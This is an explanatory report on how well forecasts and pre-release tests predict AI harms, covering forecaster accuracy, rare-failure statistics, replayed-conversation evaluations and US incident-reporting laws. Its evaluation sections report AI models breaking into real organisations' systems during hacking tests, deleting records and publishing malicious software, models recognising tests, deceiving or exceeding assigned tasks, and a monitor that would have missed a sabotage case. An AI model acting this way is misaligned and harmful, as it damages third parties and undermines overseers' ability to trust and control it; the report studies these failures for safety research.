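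Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that models reached on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, while superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concludes that superforecasters underestimated progress most. They were as accurate as the experts on the other questions, so their skill at predicting politics evidently did not carry over to AI.

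Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had made his own forecasts, reached a similar conclusion a year later in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He includes himself among those who underestimated the pace of progress.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
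| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on economic output and employment by late 2026 | No large effect (most forecasters) | No large effect |

The last row complicates the other three because forecasters underestimated the models but still judged their economic effect correctly. They were right about the effect because companies and workers take time to change what they do. Harms that depend on similar changes, such as mass unemployment, may also lag, but a harm that needs only one person with an AI subscription is less likely to.

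In the biology survey, an error in one forecast led to an error in another. Most of the experts thought that AI would not match the virologists until 2030 or later, but it did so in early 2025. By their own answers, the yearly risk should then have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%, about five years sooner than they expected. Anyone who planned the rest of the decade around the lower figure would have understated the risk fivefold. Faster progress affects the response as well as harm per use, because it gives governments and laboratories less time to prepare.

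Forecasts of when AI will overtake people have moved considerably in both directions. FutureSearch, a rival forecasting firm, notes that the team behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* pushed its dates back that year, then began to return to earlier ones in early 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

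The largest shift came in November. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, a revision covered by Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

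When several forecasters change their minds at once in response to the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks many people were only catching up with evidence they should have accepted months before. If he is right, forecasters changed their dates in November by more than the new evidence justified.

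### Repeated alarm or late harm

The harm forecasts can be scored in the same way as those for weapons, although most contain no number.

| Warning | Evidence by December 2026 | Error | Part that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 would bring fake news, impersonation and spam, 2019 | Little from GPT-2, all three from later models | Too high at first, right in kind later | Failure rate |
| Deepfakes would destabilise the elections of 2024 | 39 deceptive cases in a worldwide database | Too high | Harm per use |
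| Chatbots would harm elections mainly by producing lies | 14% of answers on how to vote wrong | Too low for honest mistakes | Manner of use |
| AI would help novices make biological weapons | No known attack, small gains in the laboratory | Not yet testable | Unknown |
| AI would help unskilled people break into computers | Hundreds of firewalls in one campaign | Right in kind, size unknown | None identified |

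People who see a pattern of false alarm can point to the top two rows and to a longer history of missed dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions about AI, and by August only one of the five it could settle had come true. The failures included forecasts that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. False alarms can also make people less likely to heed later warnings. Voters who heard that deepfakes would ruin 2024, and then saw that they didn't, had less reason to listen in 2026, when campaigns did broadcast deepfakes.

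The other side answers that most of these forecasts were early and that the harm came later. Todd found that company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated the speed of AI, and that events they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. The forecast about code roughly fits this pattern. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the month before, though this is only one firm, and it makes Claude. Everything OpenAI listed in 2019 has since happened too. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) notes that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election" and repeats the warning for the midterms.

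Forecasters can fairly defend a forecast as merely late only if they set a date or a condition. Clark set both, tying his concern to further progress, and he missed by less than two years. The Forum's two-year forecast expired in January 2026, before the midterm campaign, so it failed on its own terms. If a warning has no date and any kind of harm counts in its favour, nothing could show it to be late or wrong. Medical spam and botched software fixes are real harms, but if they counted as confirming warnings about propaganda and hackers, every forecast would be confirmed.

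The sceptics' evidence is also limited, because the harms that stayed small were ones that depended on persuading people. Fakes compete with older ways of lying that already work well. The attackers who compromised the 600 firewalls had no comparable alternative to AI, since Amazon judged that they lacked the skill to do it alone. Having been right to dismiss election scares is therefore little evidence that a warning about computer security can be dismissed.

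## Do tests before release predict how an AI model behaves in use?

Tests predict an AI model's common faults fairly well when they closely imitate ordinary use, but they are much worse at predicting rare faults and behavior in situations that nobody thought to test.

A pre-release evaluation tests a model's abilities or behaviour before the model goes into use. An ability test might check whether a model can find flaws in software. A behaviour test might check whether it refuses a request for help with a weapon, or reports honestly on work it has done. The developer gives the model a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, and a person or another model marks each answer. The result is usually a rate, such as three bad answers in 1,000.

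To work out the risk from that rate, the developer also has to estimate four things that most tests don't measure: how often similar prompts will come up in use, how many times people will use the model, how much harm one bad answer would do, and how often a filter or a human would stop it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a long chain of such estimates, some of them about misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly, and that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm. It thinks it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that appears in every situation, and it expects little harm from any that it missed because it appears only in some. Safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm, it argues,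 and it rates the overall risk as low. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the previous rating was "very low". Anthropic lists weak points in its argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

### Three thousand clean trials

If a model gives no harmful answer in 3,000 trials, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, by the same calculation that requires 299 faultless bomblets to show a dud rate below 1%. Over a billion uses, that still allows up to a million failures.

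| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 trials show no failure | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1,000 |

The clean result makes the first row unlikely but hardly distinguishes between the last two. Whether that matters depends on the failure. A thousand rude answers in a billion would be a minor nuisance, but a thousand sets of working instructions for a chemical weapon could be a catastrophe. To be 95% confident that the expected number of failures in a billion uses was below one, a developer would need about three billion trials without a failure.

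### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to get more information out of a small test. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that fails to get a harmful answer once might succeed once in a million attempts. The researchers therefore estimated each prompt's chance of getting a harmful answer, instead of marking it as a pass or a fail. They then looked at how the highest chance in a set of prompts grew as the set got larger.

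The growth followed a regular pattern, which an invented example can show. If the most effective of 100 prompts works once in 1,000,000 tries, and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10,000, the number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. The method assumes that it will fall by a third again with every further tenfold increase in prompts:

| Prompts | Number of zeros | Chance that the most effective prompt works |
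|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The last two rows are forecasts. In the study, Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest chances in each test set.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. For each of four models, the researchers treated 100 to 1,000 of these prompts as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as later use. The forecast for the most effective prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler statistical method was wrong by an average factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value, which is the more dangerous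 kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

In most of these checks, Jones and colleagues calculated how likely a model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller trial where one model answered freely, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most effective prompt would work more than half the time. Another experiment used job descriptions for an AI assistant as prompts and tested whether the assistant would choose options that gave it more power or kept it from being switched off. The forecasts were off by five percentage points on average, compared with twelve for the simpler method, but the assistant only answered multiple-choice questions.

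The simulated use was at most about 1,000 times larger than the test, but a billion uses would be a million times larger than a test of 1,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues thought the trend would continue that far but did not have the resources to check. They also drew the test prompts and the simulated-use prompts from the same source, whereas people trying to misuse a model change their approach when it refuses.

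Finding real examples of a rare fault still takes a lot of sampling. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026) compares methods for producing realistic transcripts in which a model misbehaves. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples the model repeatedly to collect genuine cases and then trains a copy of the model on them. If a fault occurs once in a million answers, each genuine case takes about a million samples to find.

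### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tested a different approach, which addresses the mismatch between test prompts and what people ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an older model, removed the older model's last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. Automatic graders then counted the faults in the new replies. After release, the same graders counted faults in the new model's real conversations, so the researchers could compare the forecast with the outcome.

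The study covered about 1.3 million conversations that people had with four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of fault before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They checked the other versions in hindsight.

The researchers could compare forecasts from replayed conversations with OpenAI's older tests in 13 cases where a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The forecasts from replayed conversations got the direction of the change right in 12 of them. The older tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7, about as good as tossing a coin. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

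The replayed conversations had less of an advantage over a third method, which assumed that the new model would behave like the last one. They gave a better forecast for only 11 of the 20 faults in GPT-5.4, and the preregistered test showed no overall improvement. They did better where behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the better forecast for 8 of 11 faults. A method that helps mainly when behaviour changes is still useful, because a developer testing a new model most needs to know what has changed.

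The largest forecasting error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the software that ran the simulation and the software that served users. Without those differences, the largest error for any fault would have been about 2.5-fold. The M85 bomblet's makers also made a forecast that was far too low, but nobody has been able to trace the causes of that error as precisely.

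These results may overstate the method's accuracy, because the same automatic graders scored both the forecast and the outcome. If the graders miss a kind of lie, both counts will omit it and the forecast will look accurate. The conversations came only from ordinary ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. The main study left out business customers, the company's coding tool and conversations with attached files.

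Even a perfect grader would miss faults that don't appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing it. Old conversations also contain few requests for things that only the new model can do.

### When the model can tell it is a test

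An AI model may behave differently because it is being tested, unlike a shell fired on a test range. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it which came from tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Many tests had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

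A model that can identify a test when asked may still behave the same way in one. But in one set of tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning mentioned in 27% of cases that it might be under evaluation, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. These mentions, and reasoning about how a grader would judge the answer, were also more likely to affect the model's decisions in alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

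Replaying is harder for agents, which edit files and use other programs over many steps. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the other programs. When that model had little information, an automatic judge mistook the imitation for the real thing only 11.6% of the time. When it had the original record, a copy of the code and past responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used its coding agent.

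*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether public conversations could be used in place of a company's private ones, which outsiders can't normally see. The main study used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on a company's figures.

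OpenAI also looks for unexpected problems after release. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, says that some problems appear only in public use, and describes using a model to find faults from how users respond.

### Four tests that reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some tests it had thought were closed off from the internet were connected to it. The tests were "capture the flag" contests, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake by an outside partner had given it to them.

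On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. In August it found a fourth, in records that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |
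| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped after concluding that they were real |

The first three incidents discovered involved six runs. If Anthropic had picked 3,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, it would have had an 88% chance of missing all six.

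In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept calling the internet a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, and now says the models were reckless and their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 case from various points with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

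Anthropic said its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" these incidents. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. It then built a replica with these features, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after their reasoning had described the setting as a simulation, which it was. The 30% rate is therefore an uncertain guide to what they would do on real systems.

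The incidents don't give a rate of harm in ordinary use either. Anthropic had told the models to attack a computer and had removed the safeguards in its public products. It believes those safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents. But one of its newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning contained such insistent claims that nothing was real.

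A faulty connection cannot explain every case either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

Failures like these can improve later tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents with it, then wrote new evaluations based on what had gone wrong. OpenAI reports that models that did better on these evaluations also behaved more safely in use. That is encouraging, but such tests cover only faults that have already happened.

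### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August report for METR, an evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

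They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version.

The reason a model is safe affects how long its rating lasts. If it is safe because its training worked, the next model may be safe too if the company trains it the same way. But if it is safe because it can't do great harm, that assurance weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic and METR both rated the risk low as of July, but METR's reason will stop holding sooner.

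Jurkovic and colleagues called the review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the company's review.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

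Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks the difficulty goes beyond one company, and argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model behave better or only taught it to pass.

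### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it reported its actions accurately.

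The tests amounted to a forecast that GPT-6.1 would misbehave more than GPT-6 Astra in public use. Nobody can check that forecast because OpenAI shelved the model, just as nobody can say how many soldiers the cancelled American laser rifle would have blinded. Shelving the model shows that OpenAI took the result seriously. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, notes that the company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, so the delay was presumably a loss for the company.

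The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in the study of GPT-5 models, OpenAI's older tests correctly predicted the direction of change only about half the time. Those tests concerned forbidden content, though, and tests of whether an agent oversteps its instructions may be more or less accurate.

Shelving models that fail tests also distorts the record of how accurate the tests are. The public finds out about a fault the tests missed once people use the model, but a false alarm may never come to light because the model isn't released. Even if the two errors were equally common, the public record would contain mostly missed faults. A company could correct for this by replaying real conversations with the models it rejects and publishing the results, which would at least show whether the faults found in tests also appear in response to ordinary requests.

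## How far does the weapons record carry over to AI?

Forecasts of harm from AI share three weaknesses with forecasts about weapons. Testers work in more controlled conditions than users do, whether they are firing bomblets onto gravel or giving a model exam-style questions. Forecasters have to guess who the users will be, and they guessed wrong about both quadcopters and GPT-3. The people with the best data often gain from a particular answer, as the makers of the M85 did and as companies that sell AI models do. These weaknesses are a reason to expect the same kinds of error, but we can infer little from them about the size of the errors.

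### The atomic bomb and other comparisons

Writers who compare AI with a weapon usually choose the atomic bomb. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) predicts that AI will have "destructive potential similar to nuclear weapons". *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that failures of either technology could be catastrophic and irreversible, but adds that AI models spread cheaply while fission needs rare materials and complex plants. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main model, partly because AI researchers already understand deterrence, which makes the comparison easy to explain but not necessarily accurate.

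In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Sophia Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works deal with early attempts to control the technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. One lesson comes from Soviet spies, who stole secrets from the American bomb project. If rivals can copy an AI project quickly in the same way, its leaders can't count on having time for safety research just before they finish.

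None of Hatz's four groups concerns the accuracy of early estimates of harm, so this literature gives no error rate to apply to AI. Critics of the comparison also object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is software used across the economy and developed mostly by private companies. Hatz answers that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good defence of using the comparison to guide policy, but a forecaster needs past cases that resemble AI.

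*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) rejects the comparison with weapons because AI is a support function and not itself a weapon, and because claims about AI are hard to verify, whereas a test shows what a bomb can do. The second objection has weakened, since Amazon, for example, was able to document what the firewall attackers achieved with AI.

Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois AI safety law in the state's House, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald. He said governments had responded to each with safeguards instead of bans, as his bill did. His comparison is probably more useful than weapons for judging accidents, since engineers don't design cars to hurt people. Weapons are a better guide to deliberate misuse, where an attacker adapts to the defences.

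### What is different about AI

| Difference from weapons | Confidence in a forecast should be | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many purposes | Lower | No reviewer can list the normal uses |
| Developers revise it within months | Lower for forecasts of more than a few months | The model that people use may not be the one that was tested |
| Companies keep logs of its use | Higher, for a company's own service | Developers can count faults and replay old conversations |
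| It has over a billion users | Higher for common harms, lower for rare ones | Common faults soon show up, but very rare ones still happen |
| It may act on its own | Lower | It may behave differently in a test |

Usage logs and the large number of users give AI risk assessment a big advantage over weapons forecasting, because people who use weapons seldom keep such records. But developers own the logs, and outsiders rarely see them. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer receives no logs.

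Rapid revision also has an advantage, because an AI company can make a forecast for every release and check it within weeks, while an army may wait decades for a war to test its forecast. A company that did this consistently would learn much faster than weapons testers have.

The weapons record is least useful for AI that acts on its own, because no bomb can recognise a test.

### One forecast in five parts

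Suppose that before releasing a model, a developer estimates how much damage unskilled criminals will do by using it to break into businesses. In this made-up example, the developer expects 2,000 attackers to make 50 attempts each, 10% of the attempts to succeed, and each break-in to cost $20,000.

2,000 × 50 × 0.1 × $20,000 = $200 million a year

| Part | The developer's assumption | Evidence before release | Doubt |
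|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per use | $20,000 per break-in | Losses from past break-ins | Some |
| Failure rate | 90% of attempts fail | Tests on copies of real networks | Considerable |
| Scale of use | 100,000 attempts | Misuse of earlier models | Considerable |
| Manner of use | Attackers choose small businesses | Very little | Most |
| Response | Defences stay as they are | How quickly companies fixed past flaws | Some |

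Three of the five forecasts about weapons other than Second World War bombs failed on how the weapon would be used, which suggests doubting that part of an AI forecast most. If 5% of the successful break-ins hit hospitals and cost $1 million each, the damage would rise to $690 million, almost three and a half times the forecast, with the same number of attempts and the same success rate. The developer also assumed that every attacker would be a person, so its estimate would leave out a case like the Hugging Face break-in.

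The failure rate should come second because a developer may update its model halfway through the year, whereas a shell does not improve after an army buys it. If an update raised the success rate from 10% to 30% for the last six months, the year's average would be 20% and the damage would be double what it would have been without the update. Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress in the past.

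### What developers must report

Israel never told the M85 researchers how many shells it had fired, but large AI developers must now by law report some of the harm their models do. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois will require incident reports from the same date, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

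| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Reporting starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
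| First yearly summary for lawmakers | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* count the same four events as a "critical safety incident". The first two are that somebody steals or alters a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or that the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result. The third is that a catastrophic risk comes true. The fourth is that a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.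 A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage because a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control.

Most of the AI harms known so far fall below these thresholds. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The first version of New York's act was broader and also covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). The amended text leaves these out, although near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they would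 give forecasters more to learn from.

### Could anyone score a forecast with these reports?

Scoring a forecast requires a numerical prediction, a count of what happened and the number of uses. All three states require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. These summaries are in effect forecasts, but they need not include a probability. When developers report an incident, they must give the date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and, in California and New York, whether the model was in internal use. They do not have to state how many times people had used the model or how likely they had thought such an incident was.

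Outsiders will see even less. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't get California's incident reports through records requests, and that the copies sent to legislators may be redacted to protect trade secrets. The yearly summaries will combine the incidents and leave out names, so nobody could use them to match an incident to the forecast for a particular model. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

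State officials could do a little better, because they will receive both incident reports and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks that developers see in their own internal use of models. They could compare the two, but none of the laws requires them to.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check whether a developer complied with the law and followed its own safety framework, but not whether its forecasts were right. The audits may still help an investigator with access compare the old risk assessments with what happened. Auditors can see unredacted documents, and the developer must keep the full audit report until five years after it stops deploying the model.

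With thresholds this high, most yearly summaries will probably list few incidents or none. A catastrophe would show that a forecast was far too low, but showing that a forecast was too high would take many years without one.

California may change its rules. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules after several incidents of AI acting on its own, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards. Officials could make the reports much more useful by also asking for the model's name, the number of uses and the developer's earlier estimate of the risk.

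### Which error costs more?

The usual argument for precaution is that people can correct an overstated forecast later but can't undo a catastrophe. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) includes the opposing view that it is unwise to "double down on avoiding risk". People may also die if delay holds back the advances that, according to the California Legislature's findings, AI could bring in areas such as medicine and wildfire prevention.

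Whether overestimating or underestimating a risk does more harm depends on the price of the precaution. In the biology survey, certain AI abilities raised the median estimate of the yearly risk of a major epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. If such an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the added risk amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year. For a government willing to pay $10 million to prevent one death, removing that risk is worth $12 billion a year, or $2.4 billion if the experts overstated the increase fivefold.

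Suppose one safeguard would remove all of the added risk. A government that buys it because it trusts the higher figure wastes the price minus $2.4 billion if the lower figure is true. A government that doesn't buy it because it trusts the lower figure loses $12 billion minus the price if the higher figure is true.

| Price of the safeguard per year | Loss if the forecast was too high | Loss if the forecast was too low |
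|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $2.6 billion | $7 billion |
| $7.2 billion | $4.8 billion | $4.8 billion |
| $11 billion | $8.6 billion | $1 billion |

Overstating the risk costs less than understating it only if the safeguard costs less than $7.2 billion. By the same reasoning, evacuating London's children was a better response to the exaggerated forecasts of 1939 than emptying the hospitals.

Some overstated forecasts add danger as well as expense. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* warns that comparisons with the nuclear arms race feed fears that China will overtake the United States in military AI, which could push both countries to move faster. Hatz cites a model of such races in which spending on safety can raise total risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

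Overstating and understating a model's danger harm different people. If a developer overstates the danger, it loses sales and its customers wait, as happened when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If it understates the danger, much of the harm falls on people who never chose to use the model, such as the owners of hacked firewalls. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, including forecasts that turn out badly wrong.

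The existing penalties are small. They apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so California's maximum of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The first version of New York's RAISE Act allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's SB 53 lost its liability provisions and that technology industry lobbying weakened the law. Only a state's attorney general can seek these penalties, although victims may still be able to sue under other laws.

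Developers thus have more reason to understate harm than to overstate it, as do users of weapons when the harm is unintended. But a company that fails to foresee a disaster may damage its reputation and lose customers, and a company may gain attention by calling its model dangerous.

Nuclear liability law suggests one way to change these incentives. Hatz describes laws that make plant operators liable for accidents, often up to a limit, and require them to buy insurance or rely on a government guarantee. Similar rules for AI would give insurers a financial reason to check a developer's forecasts, but insurers could not set premiums without the incident data that the three states keep confidential.
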